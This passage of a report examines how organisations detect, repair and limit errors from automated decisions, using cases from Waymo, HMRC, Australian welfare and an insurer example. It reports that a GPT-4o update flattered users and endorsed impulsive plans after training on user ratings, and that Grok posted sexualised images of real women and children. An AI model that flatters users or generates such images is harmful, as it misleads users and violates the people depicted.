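DEWR accepted the recommendations addressed to it, according to its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025). Its announcements page now lists compensation principles under the title "Invite to claim approach". If this means people must submit a claim before they receive anything, the 15% response rate suggests that many will miss out.

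How an organisation handles redress also matters to the people it wronged. The Public Service Ombudsman's *Compensation schemes are vital when the state fails*, a British commentary, describes a compensation scheme as another encounter between citizen and state, which can make the original failure worse or begin to repair it. A letter that clearly admits the error, explains how staff calculated the payment and includes the money would probably do more good than a request for old documents.

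### Correcting what other organisations received

A wrong decision can persist in other organisations' records after the original organisation has reversed it. In Australia, DEWR, Services Australia and the job seeker's provider each hold part of the job seeker's history. Services Australia says it notifies DEWR when it corrects a record and reverses a penalty. The provider needs the correction too, because it could otherwise use the old failure as grounds for stricter treatment.

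The insurer may have sent its denials to brokers, hospitals and a database that other insurers consult. If 20,000 claimants get their money but the database still lists their claims as invalid, another insurer may charge them more next year. The insurer should send each recipient a correction, ask for confirmation and check a random sample some weeks later. It should also remove the wrong denials from any data it uses to train its own models.

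### Why appeals repair few decisions

An organisation that corrects only the decisions people appeal is likely to miss most of its errors. In KFF's 2024 figures for Medicare Advantage, people appealed only 11.5% of denials and usually won, so appeals changed about 9 of every 100 denials. At the same rates, the insurer would correct about 1,900 of its 20,000 wrong denials. Wrongly denied claimants may be more likely to appeal than others, but even if they appealed at three times the 11.5% rate and always won, about 13,000 wrong denials would stand.

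Reviewing decisions without waiting for people to appeal can correct many more of them. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers had recorded against job seekers in the Penalty Zone. After speaking to the job seekers, it rejected about 4,900 of the recorded failures (27%), commonly because the person had been ill or confused about what they had to do. These investigations took place before any penalty, but the job seekers' payments had already stopped while they waited.

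The cancellation letter made it harder for job seekers to appeal. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that it did not give detailed reasons and mentioned the right to a review in small print at the end. In one of four recorded investigations that his office examined, the official did not mention that right either. DEWR could not tell him how many provider decisions job seekers had challenged, because its computer system did not hold the data in a usable form.

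Even with a clear letter, people would have had no way of knowing that officials had skipped a step. In a statement on a different case, reprinted by Magnetic Community News, Ombudsman Iain Anderson said that people who do not know an agency is misapplying the law "cannot make an informed choice" about seeking a review. An internal reviewer who shared the agencies' misunderstanding would probably have upheld the cancellation.

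Appeals are more useful for finding faults. If one successful appeal over the misread clause prompts the insurer to search its records, all 20,000 claimants can get their money, including those who never complained.

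## Fixing the system and testing the fix

The insurer's corrected release goes live on day 40, but nobody can know that day whether it works. The correction may miss some of the claims it was meant for, or get claims wrong that the old version handled correctly. In November 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, updated its cars because some had driven past stopped school buses, but more cars drove past stopped school buses in the following weeks.

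### Four kinds of fix

Engineers can return to the previous version, put a rule or filter on top of the system, change the instructions they give a language model, or retrain the model. The times below are rough and don't include testing.

| Fix | Time needed | Reach | New errors it can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version | Hours, if the old version is still available | Everything the release changed | Faults that the release had cured come back |
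| Rule or filter on top | Hours to days | Only the cases it matches | It overrides correct decisions or conflicts with another rule |
| Changed instructions | Minutes to hours | Potentially every output | Side effects on unrelated tasks |
| Retraining | Weeks to months | Potentially every decision | Errors in cases the old model got right |

Engineers can return to the previous version (a rollback) once they know which release caused the fault, even if they don't know why. But a rollback also undoes everything else in the release. Suppose the release that misreads the clause also fixed an older fault that had caused 200 wrong decisions a day. Rolling it back would prevent 500 wrong decisions a day and bring back 200. That is worth doing while engineers look for the cause, as long as someone tells the reviewers that the older fault has returned. A rollback doesn't help when the software is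 out of date because the law has changed, as in Australia.

A rule added on top of the system is easier to target at specific decisions, but it can replace one kind of error with another. In the earlier example, the system denied 1,000 claims a day under the misread clause, half of them wrongly. A rule that paid all 1,000 would stop 500 wrong denials but cause 500 wrong payments. The error rate would stay the same, although claimants would be much better off.

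Changing a language model's instructions takes minutes, but the effects are hard to confine. For example, Anthropic's instruction to keep answers short made its programming assistant write worse code. If the insurer added an instruction that storm cover includes fences, the model might start approving claims for fences that had simply rotted.

Retraining changes the system more than other fixes do. Suppose it lowers the insurer's error rate from 0.5% to 0.4%, or from 500 wrong decisions a day to 400. If the old model also made 250 of those 400 errors, the other 150 affect people whom it would have treated correctly. The overall error rate doesn't show these new errors, so the insurer should compare the two models claim by claim.

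These fixes can follow one another. The insurer might roll back today and retrain over the next two months.

### Why one release reaches everyone

Waymo owns its cars and updated the software in all 3,067 affected by the school bus fault within two weeks. When a carmaker recalls a faulty brake, owners have to take each car to a garage, and some never do. Every Waymo car runs a copy of the same program, so an update spreads as fast as engineers choose to release it, even if it introduces a fault, as the release that caused the school bus problem did.

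A ticket can teach the human driver who receives it, but it changes nothing in a driverless car until engineers change the software. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026), police in the Austin school district found that about 98% of people ticketed for passing a school bus in one semester did not get a second ticket. Waymo had received 24 tickets by mid-January. The comparison is a little unfair, because a fleet meets far more buses than any single driver.

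### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The company had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, when one of its cars had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes wrongly classified the car as blocking the bus. The car then drove on to clear the path while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

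| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues the release, which reaches most of the fleet in mid-September |
| 22 September | First event that Waymo attributes to the fault; on the same day, a Waymo car drives around a stopped bus in Atlanta |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee approves a fix |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
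| 1 December | Austin's school district records its first violation after the fix |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus in Austin after a remote worker gives it a wrong answer |
| November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo finished installing the fix 56 days after the first known event. The recall formally recorded this completed repair, and Waymo did not take any cars off the road for it. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office had emailed Waymo to ask whether it planned to file a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo knows of no collisions related to the fault.

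#### Who noticed

Most of the public evidence came from cameras that did not belong to Waymo. The television station WXIA aired video of the Atlanta incident, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The station's report prompted the investigation, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). In Austin, all 519 of the school district's buses have cameras, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Software picks out possible violations, a contractor's staff filter them, and the police decide whether to send a ticket.

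Waymo said in its recall report that its own "field monitoring" found the first event, and that its engineers identified the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. The report doesn't explain what field monitoring involves, so it is unclear whether Waymo was sampling its cars' encounters with buses. NHTSA asked the company how it had first learned of each incident. Austin could use the bus cameras to check Waymo's claims independently.

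#### What happened after the fix

Waymo made those claims while violations were still occurring. ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* reports that Waymo said in October that it had already made improvements. On 5 November Waymo wrote to the school district, Austin ISD, that software updates were in place. The district replied on 20 November that it had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's letter. The last was on 14 November, nine days after the letter, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, so some of the cars in those five violations may still have been running the old software.

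Old software can't explain the violation on 1 December. FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses* (2025) quotes the police chief as saying the bus had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute. That month, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025), Waymo's safety chief said the updates had improved performance to a level "better than human drivers". Austin recorded further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 and 14 January.

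That makes six known violations in the 58 days after 17 November, compared with 19 in the 88 days up to 14 November. The weekly rate fell from 1.5 to 0.7. But if about three of the later weeks were school holidays, a fall this large would happen by chance about a third of the time. Waymo's statement that it had seen "material improvement" may be true, but Austin had too few known violations by then to show it.

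The violations probably continued in part because the fix addressed only one cause. Waymo linked 12 tickets to the software it released on 20 August, but Austin alone had counted 19 violations by mid-November, the first on 19 August. Atlanta's six cases went back to May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Waymo said that in the September incident there, the car had approached from an angle at which the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible. A car that can't detect the signals could pass the bus even if its software always gave way to them.

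The incident of 12 January had a different cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, describes an empty Waymo car that correctly stopped for a bus on a road with several lanes. Three other vehicles passed the bus. The car's software sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. In all, six vehicles passed the bus. Nobody was hurt, and the investigation is still open. An update that changed only how the car weighs its priorities could not have prevented the worker's mistake.

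The school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road in the mornings and afternoons when buses were running. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). But in 2026, after its cars had entered closed construction zones on freeways, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed a remedy, according to NHTSA's recall notice. Such a restriction reduces the number of rides, but it guards against every cause at once, including those that engineers haven't found.

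#### The recall query

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the date Waymo gave for completing the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, but it has not found that the fix failed.

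Most incidents can occur after a fix even if the fix helped. In Waymo's case, the period after the fix was longer than the period before it, and school districts were by then looking for Waymo cars in their footage. The total number of incidents might help in judging the fix, but *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post based on NHTSA's filing, reports that the agency marked that number as confidential.

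Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. This is compatible with NHTSA's statement, because the later incidents could all have happened before then. If true, it would also be good evidence of improvement. Austin's schools were open for roughly 20 weeks between the end of March and early November, and at the previous autumn's rate there would have been about 30 violations in that time. This assumes that the cars met as many buses as before and that police kept issuing tickets in the same way. The claim is also Waymo's own, and citations don't cover every incident, since by Waymo's account even the first known event did not lead to a citation.

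#### What a rate per encounter would require

Neither side has published the most useful figure, the share of encounters with a stopped school bus in which the car wrongly drives on. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's safety chief as mentioning "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country. That figure could include moving buses, which a car may lawfully pass. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had met a stopped school bus.

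Waymo might get the wrong violation rate if it relied on its logs alone. If the software fails to recognise a stopped bus, it may record neither an encounter nor a violation. Bus cameras pick out vehicles that pass a stopped bus but not those that wait. Matching the buses' locations and stop times with the cars' routes would give a count of encounters that depends on neither the software's detection of buses nor the cameras. Waymo would then need to report the violation rate separately for each software version and type of road, using the same definition of a violation before and after the fix.

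### OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI undid a faulty release much faster. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI gave the dates and causes a week after the rollout in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On the night of Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. It began a rollback on Monday and completed it about 24 hours later, about four days after the rollout ended.

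The fault at OpenAI was easier to deal with than the one at Waymo. Millions of people could see the flattery in ordinary conversations and complain about it, whereas Waymo linked 12 tickets to its fault over seven weeks. OpenAI also had an older version it was content to use. Waymo didn't explain in its recall report why it didn't return to its earlier software, but a rollback would have undone every other change since August, and the earlier software had also passed buses in the Atlanta cases.

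The update had done well in OpenAI's usual automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of the tests it used to approve releases specifically measured flattery. OpenAI thinks the flattery came partly from a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting it.

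A trial on real users therefore did not protect against flattery, because people often enjoy it. The insurer would make the same mistake if it tested a fix by counting complaints, because a version that overpaid everyone would score best.

OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery, let some users try new versions early and give feedback, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release. It also promised to give weight to testers' impressions even when the numbers looked good. Its account includes no measure of how well these commitments work.

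### Testing a fix before and after release

The insurer can start by testing the fix on the about 80 wrong denials it found through random reviews over the 40 days of the fault. Engineers should run all 80 cases through the corrected version, several times each if it is a language model. If any case fails, the fix isn't ready. Passing all 80 is weak evidence that the fix works, because the engineers probably used the same files to write it.

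A more informative test is to run a week's claims, 700,000 in all, through both versions and look at where the decisions differ. If the fix does only what it should, it will change about 3,500 decisions, all denials under the misread clause. If it changes 9,000, it is also doing something else. Staff can read a few hundred of the changed decisions to see whether the new ones are right.

Replaying a driving incident is harder because once the simulated car waits for the bus instead of driving on, the recorded traffic behind it no longer behaves as real drivers would. The replay therefore becomes less reliable the longer it runs.

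#### Near variants

The next step is to test the fix on slightly altered versions of the failed cases. For the insurer, that means claims for fences instead of sheds, damage with two causes instead of one, or a letter that never names the clause. The test should also include claims the system ought to deny, in case the fix has made it approve too many.

Waymo and the school district tried something similar in early December. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that he had provided seven buses of different makes, and that Waymo tested two of its cars with them in a parking lot for four hours. "Two or three" violations followed the test. A parking lot test can show whether cars recognise different buses and lights, but the real incidents suggest harder situations to test. One car came from a side street, and another drove on after the bus had been stopped for almost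 a minute. *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* (The Independent, 2026) describes video from 19 December in which a car appeared to slow without stopping as an adult and a child crossed in front of it. In a January incident, other vehicles were already passing the bus. The tests should also include remote workers answering the car's questions under realistic conditions.

Testing variants matters because a system can get competing priorities wrong in more than one way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's cars entered construction zones partly because the software wrongly prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards. The school bus fault also involved a wrong priority. A fix that kept cars stopped for school buses would be a poor one if it made them block an ambulance.

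#### Release to part of the traffic

Suppose the insurer sends a random tenth of the claims under the misread clause, 500 a day, to the corrected version. Reviewers check 100 of those and 100 decided by the old version, without knowing which is which. The old version gets 10% wrong, so they should find about ten errors in its batch. If they find none in the corrected version's batch, the fix has almost certainly reduced errors, because the chance of 100 clean reviews at the old error rate is about 0.003%. Testing both versions on the same days also rules out other explanations, such as the end of the storm season.

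By the rule of three, it takes 600 clean reviews, or six days, to show that the fix has brought errors under the clause down to the usual 0.5%. Meanwhile, the old version would wrongly deny another 2,700 claims, unless the insurer had suspended denials under the clause. It makes more sense to extend the fix to everyone after a clean first day and keep reviewing for the rest of the week.

#### How many clean encounters are enough

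The number needed depends on the claim. With 95% confidence:

| Failures since the fix | Encounters needed to show a rate below 0.1% | Below 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 63,000 |

If Waymo's cars met 3,000 stopped buses a week, the 12 tickets between 25 September and 14 November would represent about 1 failure in 1,800 encounters. Waymo would then need about 5,400 encounters without a failure, or just under two weeks, to show that the rate had fallen at all, and about 54,000, or 18 weeks, to show that it had fallen by nine-tenths. A single failure in that time, such as the one on 1 December, would raise the 18 weeks to about 28. Waymo may have had simulations or other data behind its claim to be better than human drivers, but two or three weeks on the road could not have established a nine-tenths improvement.

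These figures assume that somebody notices every failure. Austin has a camera on every bus, but other cities may not. If only half of all failures are noticed, Waymo needs twice as many encounters. Failures in rare situations could also be missed. If 1% of encounters involve a car arriving from a side street, 5,400 encounters without a failure include only about 54 of that kind, and the cars could still be failing in one in 18 of those.

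## Deciding which errors must be caught before they take effect

After-the-fact review prevents lasting harm only if the organisation can find a fault, stop it and repair the decision before the harm becomes permanent:

detection delay + stopping delay + repair time < time until the harm becomes lasting

In the insurer's timeline, the left side is 120 days: 30 to recognise the fault, 10 to stop it and 80 to pay everyone. A claimant denied on day 0 could wait all 120 days, and one denied on day 39 could wait up to 81. If the harm becomes lasting before payment arrives, review can still protect people the fault would have affected later, but only a check before the decision took effect would have helped those already affected.

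A late refund often meets the condition. If the insurer pays after 120 days with interest, a claimant with savings has lost little, but one who needed the money for rent may have lost her home by then. Whether an error meets the condition can therefore depend on whom it affects.

Whether a wrongful refusal of treatment must be caught before it takes effect depends on the illness. Many patients can wait a few weeks for a routine operation, but a serious infection can kill within days. Later reversals are far too slow for such an infection, since most of the wrongful refusals in the Medicare sample still stood three months later.

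A published image becomes impossible to fully retract almost at once, because anyone who sees it can save a copy that the publisher will never find. A collision does its harm within a second, and no later review helps the person who was hit.

### Britain's child benefit suspensions

In 2025 Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), suspended Child Benefit payments to 23,794 claimants because travel records suggested that they had moved abroad. Most turned out to be entitled to the money. The system matched two sets of records and did not use machine learning, but an organisation that uses AI to flag people must also choose whether to contact them before or after stopping their payments. The fullest account is *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the country's public spending watchdog.

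HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families and may not hear from a family between a child's birth and 16th birthday. If the parents emigrate without telling HMRC, the payments can continue for years. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, receives passenger details from airlines. In a 2024 pilot, it checked a random sample of 200,000 claimants against those details and identified 4,262 who appeared to have been abroad for more than 12 weeks.

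The Home Office had warned that its data could not establish where somebody lived. The records include people who planned to travel but cancelled, and the pilot used only flights, so a person who flew out and came home by ferry seemed not to have returned. Experienced HMRC staff therefore looked for each claimant in payroll tax records and dropped 527 who evidently still worked in Britain. After a few other exclusions, HMRC suspended payments to 3,656 people and asked them to prove they lived in the country. It judged 61% of them ineligible and estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in wrong payments.

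HMRC took the 61% as support for suspending payments immediately. But the other 1,411 claimants were eligible and went without their money while they proved it. HMRC also ended payments to people who did not reply, so the 61% may include some who were eligible.

#### What changed after the pilot

At a workshop in May 2025, HMRC staff decided to move the payroll check to the end of the process because the experienced staff they had planned to use were unavailable and they thought the check was too complicated for temporary workers. They also approved a longer letter, with 14 pages and more than 70 questions, for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbouring countries). The Home Office also accidentally searched five years of travel records instead of 12 months. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants matched was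 about the same as before.

No senior official was responsible for approving these decisions. A cross-government board approved wider use of the travel data in July 2025, but HMRC had not told it about the planned changes, and HMRC's internal process was outside the board's remit anyway. The pilot's good results came from a process that HMRC no longer used.

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, August–October 2025 | Second rollout, from March 2026 |
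|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll check | Before the enquiry | After suspension, from late October | Before the enquiry |
| Payments stop | At once | At once | After at least a month's notice |
| Travel records | Flights | Flights | Flights, ferries and Channel Tunnel |
| Enquiries opened | 3,656 | 23,794 | About 4,100 by 27 July 2026 |

#### How the fault surfaced

HMRC opened between 200 and 450 enquiries a week until mid-September, then sped up until it opened 5,240 in the week of 20 October. When it began to speed up, it had closed only about 250 of the roughly 2,000 enquiries it had opened, so it could not yet know how many of the people it had suspended were eligible.

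Calls about the scheme were an early sign of the problem. HMRC handled 403 in the week of 22 September and 1,131 the week after. It had expected more calls as the scheme grew. Its complaint figures did not show the problem because they combined all Child Benefit claims. HMRC recognised the problem around mid-October, as MPs and journalists also began to raise cases.

The errors therefore took about ten weeks to detect, and HMRC took about two more to stop suspending payments. From 20 October until it stopped, it suspended payments to roughly 5,600 more people, nearly a quarter of the total. If they were as likely to be eligible as the others, about 3,400 of them were entitled to their money. Stopping still did a lot of good, because HMRC postponed some 14,700 further matches until the second rollout.

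HMRC then ran a simplified payroll check on the open cases and automatically restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. It apologised, let other claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone and gave people four more weeks to reply. By the end of December it had closed 93% of the cases that it eventually confirmed as eligible.

#### How many were eligible

By April 2026 HMRC had confirmed 14,156 (59%) of the 23,794 claimants as eligible and 38% as ineligible. The National Audit Office's press summary puts the number eligible at "over 8000", apparently because it leaves out the 5,327 whom HMRC cleared through payroll records. In September, HMRC's chief executive told Parliament's Treasury Committee that about 14,400 claimants were eligible and 9,300 ineligible, with about 100 cases still open (Marks, 2026).

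Neither number is exact. HMRC accepted some people's word over the telephone, which probably let a few ineligible claimants through. Some of the 9,300 may also be eligible people who gave up or never received the letter. HMRC's count of ineligible claimants fell by about 300 between March and July as people asked it to reconsider.

If HMRC had kept the payroll check, it would not have suspended payments to about 5,300 eligible claimants. Another 8,800 eligible claimants did not show up in that check, perhaps because they were self-employed or not working, so HMRC would have suspended their payments anyway. The decision to stop payments before asking claimants, which HMRC had already made in the pilot, did more harm than the missing check.

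#### Savings, costs and missing measurements

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million gross, compared with the £128 million it had originally expected from the first year. Before the rollout, it forecast savings of £366 million over five years. Including some smaller schemes, the forecast was £389 million for a cost of £28 million, or about £14 saved for every £1 spent. Marks now expects lower savings. When the National Audit Office reported in June, HMRC had not yet calculated the cost of fixing the problems.

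HMRC also has no data on how long eligible families waited for their payments to resume. That wait is the repair time in the condition above, so HMRC doesn't know how often it met the condition. It had targets for finding ineligible claims but none for how it treated eligible ones, and it could not say how many people had received the 14-page letter.

It cites the low compensation paid as a sign that the harm was limited. By April 2026 it had paid a total of £3,200 to 51 people. But it offered compensation only to claimants who could show loss or distress, and a parent who borrowed money for a month may never have asked for it. The number of claims is therefore weak evidence of how much harm was done, for the same reason that appeals are weak evidence.

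Asking families before suspending their payments would have cost HMRC little. The average family receives about £37 a week in Child Benefit, so paying 9,300 ineligible families for another month would have cost about £1.5 million, or 2.5% of the savings, and HMRC could have tried to recover it. Suspending payments to the 14,400 eligible families for a month withheld about £2.3 million they were entitled to.

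#### The second rollout

When HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026, it gave claimants at least a month to reply before suspending payments. Those who did not reply had a further month before HMRC decided whether to end their payments. It asked for two kinds of evidence instead of four and excluded several groups that the travel data often misrepresented, such as people from Northern Ireland who had left through the Republic of Ireland. It also opened only 50 cases a week at first, and a separate team checked every one.

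HMRC raised the number of cases it opened to 100 a week in the second half of April. At that pace it would have opened about 1,800 by 27 July, but Marks reports almost 4,100, so it must have sped up considerably. It had closed only about 650 of them.

Marks says that almost half of those 650 claimants were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. The comparison is premature, because the cases that close first can be very different from the rest. In the first rollout, only 8% of the cases closed by the end of November 2025 were ineligible. Whatever the final percentage, the second rollout is safer mainly because an eligible person who answers the letter in time keeps the money.

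### How an error reaches further decisions

The simplest way for an error to spread is by repetition. HMRC opened enquiries on 826 claimants in Northern Ireland, and 744 of them (90%) were eligible. Many people there fly out from one airport but return through Dublin and across the land border, where nobody records their arrival. This gap in the data led to the same wrong inference about many families.

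An error can also pass from one organisation's records into another's. If a parent cancelled a holiday because a child was ill, the Home Office might still hold a record of the booked flight. That record did no harm at the Home Office, but once the Home Office passed the match to HMRC, the family could lose its benefit. Restoring the payments would not correct the record that caused the suspension. The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most other British benefits, is considering whether to use the same travel data.

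Finally, a system's output can become evidence for a later decision. In Australia's penalty system, a failure that an employment provider wrongly recorded could count towards a job seeker's next, heavier penalty. Similarly, HMRC suspended benefit after a match, terminated it if the claimant did not respond, and demanded that some claimants repay earlier benefit. Marks says that HMRC now wants to search a longer period of travel again, while taking steps to avoid investigating people twice for the same risk.

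All of this makes errors take longer to repair. Where records spread quickly, the organisation should therefore wait to share them until the period for objections has ended, even if the decision itself takes effect at once.

### Images that nobody could recall

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. From late December 2025, people on X used it to alter photographs of women and children so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. Grok was doing what users asked, so it had not malfunctioned in the usual sense, but each image could harm the person in it as soon as it appeared.

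Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million Grok images on X between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. The New York Times journalists ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find those showing women and one to judge whether they were sexual, and people checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

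The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, drew a random sample of 20,000 images over 11 days. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaled up to 4.6 million images, that gives about three million. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000.

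The sample is large enough that the sampling error on the 65% is less than one percentage point. The estimate for children is less precise, with a 95% range of about 19,000 to 28,000 even if every image was classified correctly. The definition of a sexualized image affects the totals much more than sampling error does. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that CCDH counted any photorealistic image of a person in underwear or swimwear and did not check users' prompts. Its three million therefore includes images of invented people and perhaps of some people who had consented. The New York Times figure is lower partly because it covers only women and was meant to be conservative.

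Other researchers had noticed the problem within days. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), dated 5 January, found that 53% of more than 20,000 images showed people in minimal clothing. Two days later, Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported one researcher's count of about 6,700 sexualised images an hour.

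The feature launched on 29 December. X limited image generation to paying users 10 or 11 days later, on 8 January according to Conger and colleagues or 9 January according to *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research* (Gilmour, 2026). On 14 January, 16 days after the launch, X said Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. At the average rate in the New York Times estimate, Grok posted about 600,000 sexualised images of women between the AI Forensics report and the first restriction. The restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website.

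Detection was fast compared with the other cases in this reference, but it made little difference to the people in the pictures. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still public on X. Engadget reports that even after X removed a post, the image remained available at its direct address. People had also saved copies, which nobody can count.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, proposed in November 2026 that platforms take down intimate images within 48 hours of a report. It is also pressing platforms to use hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each upload with those of known images. This can block copies of images that have already been identified, but not new images. Ofcom opened an investigation of X in January, and its October update announced no finding.

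The EU has instead banned AI "nudification" tools, and the ban took effect in early December 2026, according to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. She also notes that X's three annual risk reports under EU law never mentioned Grok. A tester who typed a few obvious requests before launch would probably have found the problem in minutes.

### Ways to limit harm before review

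An organisation that can't repair a decision in time has to prevent it, make it conditional or make fewer such decisions. The table compares four ways to do this at the insurer.

| Measure | Effect | Cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person checks the riskiest decisions first | Up to 125 wrong decisions a day never take effect | About 275 correct decisions a day have to wait | Errors that nothing flags |
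| Notice before effect | People can object before they lose anything | Every such decision waits for weeks | Urgent cases, and people who don't reply |
| Rate limit | Fewer wrong decisions while a fault runs | A backlog, including correct decisions | People affected before anyone notices |
| Release to 5% of cases | About 380 extra wrong decisions instead of 7,650 | Improvements reach most people later | Faults too rare to appear in the 5% |

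#### Holding decisions for a person

The figures in the first row come from the AI screener described earlier. Staff would find the same 125 errors whether they reviewed decisions before or after they took effect, but either way they couldn't read 1,045 of the flags raised each day. With later review, the decisions behind those flags would stand, whereas holding them for review would keep claimants waiting in a queue that grew every day. To hold flagged decisions, the insurer would have to use the stricter threshold, which produces about 450 flags.

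It could also choose which denials to hold based on how harmful an error would be. If 200 of the day's denials concern urgent treatment and 5% are wrong, reading all 200 would stop up to ten wrong denials. This would take half the team and catch far fewer errors than the screener finds, but these are the errors that nobody can repair later.

People are too slow to review some decisions in advance, such as whether a car should brake. For Grok, checking about 490,000 images a day at ten seconds each would have taken around 170 people working eight-hour shifts. Automatic refusal is the realistic check in such cases, but it also has gaps. After X's January restrictions, Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

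#### Notice

Notice works when the decision takes something away and the person affected can tell whether it is right, as a parent can tell whether she lives in Britain. It works less well when the answer depends on documents that people have lost or rules they have never seen, and some people won't open the letter. When Australia's employment department asked people for information about their cancelled benefits, only 15% replied. A second letter or a phone call before the payment stops would reach some of those who don't reply.

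Notice was no use for the Grok images, because the person who asked for a picture knew about it but the person shown in it did not.

#### Rate limits

A rate limit reduces the damage from a fault even if nobody has identified it. If HMRC had kept to its early pace of about 290 enquiries a week, it would have suspended payments to about 3,900 people by the end of October instead of 23,794. Capping Grok at its December volume would have cut its output in the first nine days by 93%. If the share of sexualised images of women had matched the New York Times estimate, Grok would still have produced about 128,000 of them, so a cap is a poor substitute for refusing the requests.

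The limit should rise only when results justify it. HMRC also began slowly, in August 2025, but sped up as scheduled before it had results from most of its cases.

#### Limited release

Suppose the release that doubles the insurer's error rate handles only a random 5% of claims, or 5,000 a day, and staff spend all 400 daily reviews on those. By the cautious CUSUM estimate given earlier, they still need about 6,120 reviews, or 15 days, to detect the rise. But the release now causes 25 extra wrong decisions a day instead of 500, which adds up to about 380 instead of about 7,650 by the time the alarm goes off.

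This works only because the reviewers concentrate on the new version. If the insurer spread its 400 reviews evenly over all claims, only 20 a day would fall on the new version. Detection would take 306 days at 25 extra wrong decisions a day, so the total number of extra wrong decisions would again be about 7,650.

Nobody would review the other 95,000 claims in the meantime. That is tolerable for two weeks if the old version's error rate is well known, though the insurer might reserve 50 reviews a day to monitor the old version. Detection would then take 17 or 18 days.

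A limited release also delays improvements. If the new version were sound and prevented 200 wrong decisions a day at full release, holding it at 5% for 15 days would allow about 2,900 avoidable errors. The insurer might reasonably skip this stage for an urgent fix to a serious fault, especially if it can roll the fix back within hours.

HMRC's pilot was in effect a limited release, but it lost most of its value when HMRC changed the process afterwards.

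### The case against more checks before effect

Most decisions that a check holds up are correct. Let e be the share of held decisions that are wrong, s the reviewers' sensitivity, H the harm from one wrong decision that later repair could not undo, and C the cost of holding one decision, in staff time and delay. Leaving aside correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn, a hold is worthwhile if:

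e × s × H > C

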